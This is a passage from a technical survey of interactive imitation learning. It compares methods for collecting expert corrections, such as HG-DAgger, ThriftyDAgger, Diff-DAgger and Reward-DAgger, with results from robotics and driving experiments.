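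An engineer seldom knows the noise exactly. Sriraman and colleagues also cover unknown noise, but only if the good policy is deterministic and the noise gives no single action a probability above some limit ρ. The condition is η(1 + ρ) < 1, or equivalently 1 − η > ηρ, which means the expert must give the right action more often than the noise can produce any one wrong action. Under this condition, the number of rounds does not depend on the horizon. A mistake that the expert makes every time in the same state violates the condition, and asking again would only get the same wrong answer.

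The idea was tested by training small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out the intermediate results. With a noise-free expert, cloning learned fastest. With 20% noise per token, the interactive method, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), reached perfect accuracy, while cloning learned nothing from more than a million expert interactions. Standard on-policy distillation, which trains a student on its own rollouts by comparing its token probabilities with a teacher's, also failed. The main difference is that NAIL's student always writes its most probable token during practice, whereas standard distillation samples tokens at random.

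The test suits NAIL particularly well. After a first wrong token, the simulated expert's later answers were all random, so a student that sampled a wrong token got no useful advice for the rest of that rollout. Demonstrations had the same problem, and even at one token per number, only about one demonstration in a thousand would be free of errors (0.8^31).

Their other test used school mathematics problems, with a teacher of about 1 billion parameters and a student of 270 million. At its normal setting, the teacher solved 60% of the problems, and every interactive method clearly beat cloning. This fits the earlier point about Π, since the small student may be unable to copy the large teacher exactly. When the researchers made the teacher's sampling so random that it solved none of the problems, only one version of NAIL learned anything useful. Both tests are small, so they are better evidence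 for the mechanism than for how large models would perform.

### Paying by the label

Foster and colleagues measure expert effort in rollouts, so a demonstration counts the same as a fully labelled learner rollout. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the learner, picks one state at random from the rollout, asks the expert for its action there and updates the learner immediately. When the expert labels a whole rollout, all the labels are for the same version of the learner, so the later labels cannot take into account what it learns from the earlier ones.

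For a deterministic expert within Π, N such labels reduce the shortfall to about uT ln |Π| / N, where u is the recoverability. Suppose a live label costs C times as much as one state and action in an ordinary demonstration. The same budget then buys CN/T demonstrations, which give cloning a guarantee of about RT ln |Π| / (CN). Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u.

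Suppose a software session earns 1 for success, so R = 1. If a mistake by the learner lowers the expert's chance of finishing the job by at most 0.1, then u = 0.1, and live labels can be worth collecting if each costs well under ten times as much as an offline label. If a single mistake can ruin the session, then u = 1 and live labels lose their advantage, because they normally cost at least as much as offline ones. This calculation compares two upper bounds, so the break-even cost is only approximate.

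STAGGER used half as many labels as cloning and matched or beat it on several of four simulated robot tasks, each with 1,000 decisions per rollout. For the walking figure, interaction still looked worthwhile when a live label cost three times as much as an offline one. The gains were smaller on easier tasks. These comparisons leave out the cost of running the learner. STAGGER uses a new rollout for every label, which adds little cost in a simulator but would be expensive with a real drone.

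Most teams already have some demonstrations. Li and Zhang also propose WARM-STAGGER, which first discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations, then uses the remaining budget for live labels. Its guarantee is never much worse than the better of the guarantees for demonstrations alone and live labels alone. They also construct a task where combining the two requires a much smaller budget than using either alone, because the demonstrations give the learner a useful start and the live labels then cover the states that the demonstrations miss.

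### A checklist before calling the expert

An engineer with a cloned policy and a limited budget can work through these questions in order.

1. Does cloning still improve with more data? Train one policy on half the demonstrations and another on all of them, then run both on the task. Held-out error is no substitute, as the kart showed. If the second policy is clearly better, more demonstrations may be the cheapest next step. If not, look for states the demonstrations never reach and for information the expert has but the learner lacks. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), where the expert was an optimization program, DAgger mattered most when that program had full information.

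2. Are the actions continuous? If so, try the remedies that need no live expert. Chunking suits a system that settles by itself, such as an arm with a good position controller. Noise injection suits one that needs constant correction, if small disturbances are safe. The theory behind both concerns physical control, so it does not carry over to an agent that types commands.

3. Is the expert noisy? Give the expert the same states on two occasions and count the wrong answers. Answers that merely differ don't count, since two commands may both be sensible. Multiply the error rate by the horizon. If the result is far below 1, most demonstrations are clean and cloning remains reasonable. If it is well above 1, labels on the learner's own states are likely to be worth more than further demonstrations, unless the expert's errors are systematic.

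4. Can the expert recover from the learner's mistakes? Let the expert take over partway through some of the learner's rollouts and compare the results with runs that the expert controls from the start. A small loss means that u is probably small and that corrections are worth buying. If the expert usually fails as well, labels collected after the mistake have little to teach, and the engineer needs to catch the learner earlier.

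5. What does a label cost? Include the time the expert needs to understand an unfamiliar situation, then compare the price with R/u. Programs charge too. In the optimization study, DAgger more than doubled the training time for one type of expert, because the program had to solve a new problem at each state it had not seen before. With people, the unit of purchase matters. Li and Zhang point out that a short stretch of corrective control may cost less than separate labels for each state in it.

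## Letting a supervisor decide when to take over

The drone pilot labelled badly partly because the drone did not respond to his joystick. Human-gated collection gives the person real control. The learner acts while a person watches. The person takes over when the learner gets into trouble, then hands control back. Only the person's actions become training labels. This is now a common way to improve a robot arm that has already learned from demonstrations.

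### HG-DAgger on a road with parked cars

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) set out to teach a car from a human driver without the labelling problems of DAgger. With DAgger's β at 0, the driver steers without feedback, as the drone pilot did. With β between 0 and 1, control switches at random, which may feel like steering lag, and the driver may start to overcorrect. A higher β gives the driver more authority but makes the data more like ordinary demonstrations, and tuning β on a real car is slow and risky.

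HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) dropped β. The team first cloned a policy from demonstrations. The learner then drove until the expert judged that the car had entered an unsafe region. The expert steered back to a safe, stable position and returned control. The system stored labels only while the expert drove, pairing the expert's actions with what the learner would have observed. As in DAgger, the team pooled the data and retrained the policy after each round.

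The learner was an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained for the same task. When the networks disagree about an action, the situation is probably unlike the training data. Kelly and colleagues combined the variances of the networks' steering and speed outputs into a single number they called doubt. The system logged the doubt at each takeover. They set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of the log, because the learners in late takeovers are closest to the final one. They used the threshold to predict where the finished policy would be unsafe, not to collect data.

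The task was to weave between stationary cars, about 30 metres apart, on a two-lane, one-way road. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning, with fewer collisions and road departures per metre. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, which Kelly and colleagues tentatively blamed on the perceived lag. Their DAgger baseline started with β at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round, so the expert still made about 44% of the decisions in the fifth round. They did not test the simpler schedule that had worked well in the kart game, which sets β to 0 after the first round.

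In simulation, the doubt threshold separated safer starting positions from riskier ones. The policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started from positions with doubt below the threshold, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 from comparable positions above it.

The team also trained and tested policies on a real car among simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car, and the expert took control by turning a second steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Over five obstacle layouts, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. Judging from the reported rates, the cloned policy and DAgger each drove only about a kilometre, so the gap between HG-DAgger and DAgger could easily be chance. Kelly and colleagues treated the result as a reason for further testing.

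### What happens to DAgger's guarantee

DAgger's bound depends on ε, the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert over *all* the states it reaches. Human gating doesn't measure that rate. Suppose a lap has 1,000 decisions and the supervisor makes 50 of them. Retraining can fit those 50 labels perfectly, but the data contain no expert labels for the other 950. The 50 labels also come from somewhat different states than the learner would reach on its own, because a few seconds into a takeover the supervisor's steering has determined where the car is.

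*SafeExplorer* (2026), which studies an automatic recovery controller instead of a person, describes this kind of data collection as a DAgger round restricted to one region of states. The no-regret argument still applies to the labelled region, but extending it to the whole rollout requires assuming that the supervisor takes over whenever the learner's mistakes would matter. Faults that the supervisor overlooks, or whose harm appears only later, never enter the training loss.

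Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, treated the unlabelled stretches as approved and trained on them too in simulation. On real robots, this made their policies worse, probably because the learner's actions were of lower quality there. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, also found that imitating the robot's own successful runs made it succeed less often.

### A takeover, step by step

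By 2026, robotics teams had added several steps around the moment of takeover. This procedure combines the practice of several projects:

1. **Choose where the run starts.** Ankile and colleagues found that 95% of one policy's failures came from 25% of the starting positions, although it succeeded 86% of the time overall. They therefore place the objects where the last policy failed and use the remaining runs for positions far from any tried before.

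2. **Watch, then stop the robot and rewind.** Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, keep the last five seconds of the robot's movement in memory. When failure looks likely, the operator picks a moment in that window and the robot returns to it. The correction then starts before the error has grown.

3. **Align the operator with the robot.** Their robot has two arms and two hands with 20 joints each, which the operator controls with gloves. If the operator's hand is open while the robot's is closed, an immediate switch makes the robot open its hand. The recording then starts with that jump, which has nothing to do with fixing the mistake. A display shows both poses so that the operator can match them. *AutoIntervene* (2026) uses another arrangement, in which the operator moves a pair of "leader" arms that the robot's arms follow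 and doesn't have to reposition them before correcting.

4. **Blend the commands.** For two seconds after the switch, Zhu, Yao and colleagues move the hand command steadily from the last one before the takeover to the operator's live one. After one second, the robot receives the midpoint. The recording keeps the operator's live command as the label, not the mixture.

5. **Finish, and demonstrate again if necessary.** If the robot has dropped an object, the correction shows how to pick it up but not how to carry it without dropping it. Ankile and colleagues then have the operator reset the objects to the same starting position and demonstrate the whole task. They skip this when the robot needed only a nudge.

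6. **Drop the hesitant start.** Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, train a policy that predicts 30 actions at a time, or one second of movement. They keep a 30-action chunk only if a person supplied every action in it, and discard the first few chunks after each switch, where operators hesitate or move abruptly. They also ignore the samples with the highest loss in each training batch, although, as they note, a high loss doesn't prove that the human was wrong.

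7. **Retrain on everything.** Zhu, Yao and colleagues restart each round from the same published model, and draw half of each training batch from the newest corrections.

Rewinding can return the robot's joints to an earlier position, but it may not do the same for the objects. Zhu, Yao and colleagues used no takeovers for the task of turning a marker within the hand, because the marker's earlier position couldn't be restored.

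### Mixing the two actions throughout

BlenDAgger keeps the policy involved throughout a takeover by having the robot execute (1 − α) times the human's action plus α times the policy's. Averaging opposed actions can be dangerous, so α falls towards zero when the two actions point in different directions, when the policy is in unfamiliar states, or when the human pushes hard.

If the human's and the policy's actions point the same way, the policy is fully confident and the human pushes at 30% of full strength, α is about 0.78. If the actions are opposed, or the human pushes at full strength, α is nearly zero. The system calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and smooths it from step to step.

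Unlike the dexterous-hand work, BlenDAgger uses the mixture of human and policy actions that the robot executed as the training label. On one simulated task, training on the mixture gave 27% success after three rounds, compared with 23% for training on only the human's part of the same runs. With 100 test runs per policy, that difference is too small to show which label is better. The blends also differ because the hand command starts from a fixed pose that was part of the failure, while BlenDAgger's policy keeps reacting to what the robot sees.

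### How much the corrections helped

For the dexterous hands, Zhu, Yao and colleagues collected 200 demonstrations per task. For the four tasks that allowed takeovers, they then collected two rounds of 50 corrections on one type of two-armed robot. In 20 trials per task, three of the four reached 100% success. Success on the fourth, passing a marker from one hand to the other, rose from 10% to 65% after the first round and 70% after the second. The corrected policies also outperformed policies trained on the same number of episodes from demonstrations alone. But the team estimates that 100 corrections take 3.9 hours of human work and 100 demonstrations take 2.0, so a fair comparison at equal labour would set 100 corrections against about 195 further demonstrations.

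Yu and colleagues used takeovers to improve policies for five tasks, such as folding a shirt and packing a phone. They tested each policy in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. The average success rate rose from 36.3% after training on demonstrations to 81.0% after further training on corrections. The table shows the success rate by the number of robots that collected corrections, with each robot collecting for the same amount of time. For the three harder tasks, pooling the corrections from the different runs produced the best policy.

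| Task | Demonstrations only | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots | Pooled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 85.8% | 90.8% | 98.3% | – | – |
| Folding clothes | 65.0% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 85.8% | – | – |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 0.8% | 59.2% | 59.2% | – | 60.0% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 1.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 81.7% |
| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 1.7% | 32.5% | 65.0% | 67.5% | 79.2% |

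Training on corrections from a single robot left the stool policy almost unable to do its task on other robots. Yu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits, though it also had the least data. Anyone who collects corrections on one robot should therefore test the policy on another. The project is best known for its 96 robots, but those were used in a later stage, when the robots learned from their own successful runs and people only reset the scene and marked each run as a success or failure.

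Smith and colleagues compared BlenDAgger with HG-DAgger on two real tasks and three simulated ones. Two of the authors supplied the corrections, in five rounds of 15 episodes per real task. In 20 real-robot trials per policy, BlenDAgger's final success rate was 50% for scooping almonds, against 15% for HG-DAgger, and 70% against 40% for putting a can in a cupboard. With so few trials, the cupboard gap alone could be chance, but BlenDAgger was ahead after every round on both tasks. In simulation, with 100 trials, it reached 27% against 19% for making coffee and 12% against 5% for thawing food in a microwave. Both methods levelled off at about 90% on a simpler pick-and-place task.

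Ankile and colleagues report final success rates 10 to 34 percentage points higher than HG-DAgger's on three real tasks, in a study with 2,550 test episodes overall. Their system changed both the starting positions and how actions were selected, using a learned score to choose among the policy's proposed actions. Choosing the starting positions also helped by itself when the number of supervised episodes was equal.

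These gains belong to whole procedures, so they don't show how much rewinding or dropping the hesitant start contributes.

### When people actually step in

The dexterous-hand procedure assumes that the operator notices trouble within about five seconds. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps. A separate model was trained to estimate how likely the robot was to succeed from each state. At the moment of takeover, the robot's action looked about as good as its actions elsewhere. Takeovers stood out because progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. People were reacting to this trend, so their corrections began after whatever had caused it.

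The corrections themselves scored lower than human demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues had expected uninterrupted control to yield high-quality labels. It may still yield better labels than labelling without control, but Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test this. A person who takes over has to start from an awkward position they did not choose.

Supervisors sometimes delay a takeover on purpose. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when a mobile robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. After a wait that long, a five-second rewind would return the robot to a moment when it was already stuck. Novices in the study relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping.

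Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found the same habits in simulated driving experiments. Supervisors sometimes failed to react in time, waited to see whether the policy would recover, or took over too late to prevent a crash. Training on late takeovers was less effective overall than training on prompt ones. If the expert takes the wheel just before hitting a tree, the policy learns to avoid trees at the last moment but not to stay on the road. Asking supervisors afterwards how late they were takes little effort, and their answers can help a training method assign blame to the earlier steps. Late takeovers would also distort HG-DAgger's doubt threshold, because if doubt keeps rising as the car strays, logging it late sets the threshold too high and marks dangerous states as safe.

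A supervisor's attention may get worse as the learner improves, because the supervisor has less to do and more reason to trust it. In *I3L* (2026), three operators each supervised 75 attempts by a robot arm to hang up a mug, in three rounds. The cumulative share of time under human control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, 34.6% to 19.9% for another and 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. By the end, between 40% and 55% of each operator's episodes had needed no takeover. The supervisor still has to watch those episodes, but they add no labels.

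Few studies measure workload directly. Smith and colleagues gave 14 novices the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire after they had corrected a robot with each method. The novices finished sooner and spent fewer steps intervening with BlenDAgger, but the workload scores were inconclusive about whether either method was less tiring. Data from novices was also less useful. On the almond task, the novices' HG-DAgger corrections reduced the policy's full-task success to zero.

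### How many robots one person can watch

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses runs with a single robot to estimate how much of one operator's time several robots would take. If each robot runs for T_auto seconds and needs T_int seconds of human control in that time, N robots occupy the operator for a fraction N × T_int / T_auto of the time. In the most demanding of four tasks, handling a test tube, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, so ten robots would keep an operator busy 30.8% of the time. For the least demanding task, the figure would be 8.5%.

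These averages don't show how often several robots need help at once. If the ten test-tube robots fail independently, then whenever one needs help there is about a 25% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. A robot arm can usually pause until the supervisor is free, but a moving car can't. Nobody ran the ten-robot case, and the estimate counts only the time at the controls, not the time spent noticing the problem, understanding the scene and aligning with the robot.

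Human gating also needs someone to notice when a robot needs help, and a person can't watch ten robots closely at once. Yu and colleagues suggest that limited capacity to monitor and intervene may be one reason success levelled off or fell as their fleet grew, as it did for the stool between 8 and 16 robots. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) have the learner request help itself, mainly so that a person doesn't have to watch it constantly.

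## Having the learner ask for help

In learner-gated collection, which robotics papers call robot-gated, the system decides when to call the expert, who can do other work until then. At each step, the system computes a score meant to rise when the learner is in trouble. If the score passes a threshold, the learner stops and the expert takes over. The expert's actions become training labels, as in HG-DAgger. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the score.

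### One threshold to ask, another to hand back

A gate with a single threshold passes control back and forth whenever the score hovers around it, and each switch costs the expert time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, write the supervisor's burden per run as

B = C × (L + I)

Here C is the number of takeovers, I is the average number of expert actions per takeover, and L is the time, in steps, lost in switching to the expert and back.

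Several gates were compared on a simulated robot arm that had to thread a ring over a peg. SafeDAgger, which uses one threshold, averaged 3.89 takeovers and 19.8 expert actions per run, while ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 actions. If each takeover adds L steps to the expert's burden, the totals are 3.89L + 19.8 for SafeDAgger and 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger's burden is therefore lower once a switch adds more than about eight steps, which is less than half a second for a robot that takes 20 actions a second.

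The usual remedy for frequent switching is to use two thresholds. The learner asks for help when the score rises above the higher one and gets control back only when it falls below the lower one. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) changed SafeDAgger in this way to make takeovers longer, which cut the number of switches by an average of 60% on three simulated control tasks.

### Predicting disagreement with the expert

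Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced SafeDAgger in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their driving network outputs a steering angle between −1 and 1. A second, smaller network uses the driving network's internal features to predict whether that angle would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 (a squared difference of 0.0025). Zhang and Cho chose this threshold so that about a fifth of the first training examples counted as unsafe. When the second network predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only those states are added to the training data. Zhang and Cho retrain both networks after each round.

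In a racing simulator with a rule-based expert, the learner drove without error on three unseen tracks after three rounds. DAgger improved more slowly when given the same number of randomly picked examples. The gate also helped without retraining. A policy trained only by cloning drove perfectly when the expert took over on request, which happened 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

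But a disagreement near a cliff edge matters far more than one on an open road, so a single threshold is too strict in some places and too loose in others. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) also found that a learner being taught to balance a pendulum sometimes agreed with the expert by chance in dangerous states far from its training data, and a rule based only on disagreement let it act there.

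### Measuring the learner's doubt

EnsembleDAgger uses an ensemble as the learner and lets it act only if two conditions hold:

‖ā − a\*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

Here ā is the networks' average action, a\* is the expert's action, σ² is the variance across the networks, and τ and χ are thresholds. The variance measures the same kind of doubt that Kelly and colleagues logged at human takeovers, but here it helps control who acts. The rule was designed more for safety than for saving labels, since checking the first condition requires the expert's action wherever doubt is low. On HalfCheetah, the doubt condition alone produced better learners than the disagreement condition alone, for the same loss of performance during training.

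Training several networks takes a lot of computation. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) had already estimated confidence from a single network using *dropout*, which switches off random units on each pass. *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses dropout to reduce the number of labels needed. The learner finishes its run alone, the system passes each visited state through the network 10 or 25 times, and the expert labels only the states where the outputs vary most. In a car-racing game, labelling the top 20% of states led to a successful lap in all five training runs, compared with two of five when a random 20% were labelled. On HalfCheetah, 10% of the labels were enough to match DAgger, although neither method matched the expert.

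Doubt measures how unfamiliar a state is, so it misses confident mistakes. If every pass through the network gives the same wrong action, the variance is low, the expert supplies no label and the next round repeats the mistake. When Haridas and colleagues started from an empty dataset, 30 of the 50 rounds failed in similar ways, and they suspect this was the reason. Familiar states can also be dangerous, for example when the expert has to pass close to an obstacle on every run.

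### Adding the chance of success

ThriftyDAgger addresses the familiar but dangerous states by combining novelty, measured as ensemble variance, with risk:

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Q estimates the chance that the learner will reach the goal after taking action a in state s, discounted by the number of steps it takes. Training sets Q to 1 in goal states. In other states, it moves Q towards γ times the estimate for the next state and the learner's next action, with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, Q is about 0.90 when the learner is certain to reach the goal in ten steps.

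The learner asks for help if novelty or risk exceeds its upper threshold. It gets control back when risk is below a lower threshold and the learner's action is close to the expert's. The supervisor sets only a budget, the share of steps at which the learner may ask. For a budget of 1%, the system sets each upper threshold at the value that 1% of the learner's past states exceeded. Because the two signals have separate thresholds, the learner can ask at more than 1% of steps overall. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

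The resulting policy threaded the ring in 73 of 100 unaided runs, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger, and 24 each for SafeDAgger and behavior cloning. Removing either signal reduced the number of successful runs to 49. Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. The robots finished an average of 9.2 tasks per session with 7.9 takeovers under ThriftyDAgger, compared with 3.0 tasks and 22.1 takeovers under SafeDAgger.

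### When more than one action is right

Ensembles give false alarms when a task has several good solutions. If half the demonstrations turn an object clockwise and half counter-clockwise, the networks may predict different directions even in a state that the demonstrations cover well.

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, avoid this with a *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into an action over several steps. Training adds noise to a recorded action and penalizes the network's error, or loss, in separating the two. At run time, the system applies the same test to the action the policy just generated, averaging the loss over 512 random draws. Any solution that was common in the demonstrations gives a low loss. In most tasks, the learner asks for help when, at two checks in a row, the loss is higher than 99% of the losses on the training data. The expert then finishes the run.

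With two experts who turned an object in opposite directions, the ensemble gate triggered a call for help in 29% of the runs that would have failed. The diffusion gate did so in all of them, but also in 48% of the runs that would have succeeded. In eight simulated comparisons with equal numbers of expert demonstrations, the ensemble gate led to a worse policy than plain cloning in seven and ThriftyDAgger in six, though some gaps were small. Diff-DAgger beat cloning in all eight. On the hardest task, plugging in a charger using camera images, its success rate was 84%, against 49% for cloning. The detection tests used the same threshold settings for every gate, which may not have suited the older ones.

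### Gates that adapt to the learner, or ignore it

Cai and colleagues train a network to copy the expert's decisions to intervene. Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) starts with one or two runs in which the expert chooses when to take over. In the states where the expert acted, training pushes the network's output towards −1 for the expert's action, and towards +1 for the learner's action if the squared difference between the two actions exceeds ε. A second loss term spreads these values to earlier steps, so the output can rise before the learner makes a mistake.

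The learner asks for help when its intended action scores above the 95th percentile of scores over the states it has visited. It resumes control when its action is within ε of the expert's. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions receive the +1 label, so it asks for help less often. By contrast, an ensemble gate with a fixed threshold failed to ask for help when a car ahead turned suddenly, and kept asking on a curve the learner could already handle.

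Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, monitor the inside of a *vision-language-action model*, a robot policy in which one part processes images and an instruction and passes features to another part that generates movements. From demonstrations, they compute the main directions in which these features vary. The score is

‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖

where z is the current feature vector, μ is the average over the demonstrations, I is the identity matrix and P projects onto the main directions. The score is therefore the distance from the usual pattern. After each takeover, the system also adjusts the threshold. If the expert starts by reversing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, and the system multiplies the threshold by e^(−b). If the learner would have done much the same as the expert, the request came too early, and the factor is e^b. With a step size b of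 0.1, each adjustment is about 10%.

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, take the score from outside the policy. A general-purpose model receives the camera video so far and the written instruction, and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The system calculates a rank correlation between progress and time, which is +1 for a steady rise and −1 for a steady fall. It calls the expert in either of two cases:

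- Over the last 75 steps, the correlation is below −0.9 and progress is at least 0.05 below its peak. This catches a dropped object.
- Over the last 225 steps, the correlation is below 0. This catches a robot that keeps missing its grasp.

The gate needs no access to the policy, so it can stay the same when the policy retrains.

### Return on human effort

A gate that calls the expert all the time can make every run succeed, so the success rate alone doesn't show how useful it is. Li and colleagues also report the *return on human effort* (ROHE):

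ROHE = (success rate with help available) / (1 + H/T)

H/T is the fraction of runs in which the expert takes over. Suppose a policy succeeds alone in 12 of 20 runs, and compare four gates.

| Gate | Runs with a takeover | Successful runs | ROHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Always asks | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Asks in the 8 failing runs, always in time | 8 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Asks in the 8 failing runs, in time for 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.57 |

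The last gate rescues four runs but has a lower ROHE than never asking for help. ROHE is therefore a poor measure when a failure is much worse than a call for help. This version of ROHE also counts a short takeover the same as a long one.

### How the newest gates compare

Li and colleagues tested Reward-DAgger on four simulated tasks and four real ones. In simulation, it had the highest final success rate on two of the four. On the real robot, they ran two rounds with an equal budget of expert actions and tested each policy 20 times.

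| Real task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Putting a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Moving bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Emptying a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Over all 80 final trials, Reward-DAgger succeeded 51 times, Diff-DAgger 44 and ThriftyDAgger 42. Reward-DAgger's lead of seven trials over Diff-DAgger could be chance. Reward-DAgger had the best ROHE in nine of the 12 combinations of task and round, and Diff-DAgger had the best in the other three. For these real-robot ROHE figures, a person judged whether the robot's position at the alarm was still recoverable, without carrying out the rescue.

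TimelyDAgger compares methods on 15 combinations of 11 simulated tasks and three robot models, giving each method the same budget of expert actions. Its own method produced the best policy in 13. Diff-DAgger won on one version of a plane-picking task, by 84% to 81%, and human gating won on one version of a cube-stacking task, by 76% to 67%. In these experiments, a rule stood in for the human and called a scripted expert once a failure condition was met. Human gating did worse than cloning in 12 of the 15 cases, but this is better evidence about late takeovers than about attentive supervisors.

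AIM has a clear lead on fewer tasks. In simulated driving, it succeeded in 82% of test runs, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 61% for HG-DAgger and 84% for the expert. In a grid world with several rooms, AIM succeeded in 63%, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger and 38% for EnsembleDAgger. The experts were trained networks, so the results don't show how well AIM copies people's less regular interventions. The comparison with HG-DAgger also depends on how one counts effort. Every step under observation counted toward HG-DAgger's budget of 2,000, so it collected about 900 labels in the driving task, compared with AIM's 1,900.

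### Late alarms and thresholds that don't transfer

Even a correct call for help is of little use if it comes too late for the expert to save the run. When a charger slipped in the robot's grip after 9.1 seconds, Diff-DAgger called the expert promptly. ThriftyDAgger called at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger, and the ensemble gate never called. Reward-DAgger can also be slow, because its test for stalled progress needs 225 steps, or about 11 seconds in simulation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a gate that waits for evidence of failure is poorly suited to dangerous tasks or failures that are hard to undo.

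Thresholds are another weakness, because a setting that works well on one task may not suit the next. Li and colleagues searched 3,600 settings of their gate on one task and applied the best one to three others. In the worst case, the alarm came 53% later than with a setting tuned for that task. Tuning on several tasks together largely solved the problem. Gates that depend on the policy's internals may also need recalibration each time the policy is retrained. Li and colleagues left three such methods out of the real-robot tests because 20 fresh runs were too few to calibrate them reliably.

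### Why a better detector may not collect better data

Detection scores measure whether a gate requests help in the runs that would fail, but the value of the data also depends on what the expert does after the request. In the cube-stacking case where human gating did best, TimelyDAgger's signal separated failing runs from successful ones perfectly, yet its data led to a worse policy. In the plane-picking case, Diff-DAgger collected the better data despite being the weaker detector.

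Timing explains part of this. Zhao and colleagues tested takeovers at six fixed steps in a drawer task where only the grasp was new to the learner, keeping the number of expert actions the same. Policies trained on immediate takeovers succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 78% for those trained on takeovers at step 80.

Suppose a full demonstration takes 200 actions and the learner needs help only with actions 101 to 150. With 2,000 actions, an expert can give ten full demonstrations, which include 500 useful actions. If the expert instead takes over at action 101 and finishes the task, the same 2,000 actions provide 20 corrections with 1,000 useful actions. If the expert takes over after a failed grasp, some of the actions go toward undoing the failure. The same choice of timing arises when a stronger model takes over a coding session.

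Zhao and colleagues measure this as the share of expert actions that fall within the part of the task the learner has yet to master. Across the four methods they compared, a higher share went with a better policy in 14 of 15 cases. But the share did not explain the cube-stacking case, where it was nearly equal for human gating and TimelyDAgger. The measure does not count recovery actions that stray far from a reference run, although a learner that often fails there may need them. Someone also has to mark the difficult part of the task in advance.

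Some detection errors harm the data more than others. Lee and colleagues point out that a false alarm just produces an ordinary demonstration, while a missed failure lets the robot drift into states that have little to do with the task. A score that weighs both errors equally can therefore favour the wrong gate.

### Automating the correction as well

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also automates the expert's role. Its intervention agent chooses whether to leave the learner in control, steer the robot back to the path of a successful demonstration, or run a scripted sequence of movements and grasps. The agent learns the value of each choice from task rewards, with a penalty for assistance, and the learner trains by reinforcement learning instead of pure imitation. At intervals, the system makes the learner act without help so that reliable assistance doesn't hide the learner's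 progress.

On five real tasks, the learners averaged a success rate of 89.7%, against 83.7% for the best earlier methods, and people controlled the robot for only 0.77% of training steps. Automated help and people together controlled 56% of the steps, so the system automated corrections more than it reduced the need for them. On two tasks where Lin and colleagues removed the scripted sequences, success fell to zero, so much of the human effort had moved to writing those scripts beforehand.

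## Turning recorded takeovers into training signals

No matter who triggers a takeover, the log records what the learner did just before it, when control changed hands, and what the person did next. HG-DAgger trains only on the person's actions. Other methods also use the learner's actions and the timing of the takeover, and they differ in what they assume the person meant by intervening or not intervening.

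Suppose a robot arm has ten steps to put a coffee pod into a machine. In steps 1 to 4, the learner picks up the pod and carries it to the machine. In steps 5 and 6, it drifts to one side. The operator takes over at step 7, lines up the pod and inserts it by step 10. The log records who was in control at each step, but not why the operator stepped in.

### Giving the corrections more weight

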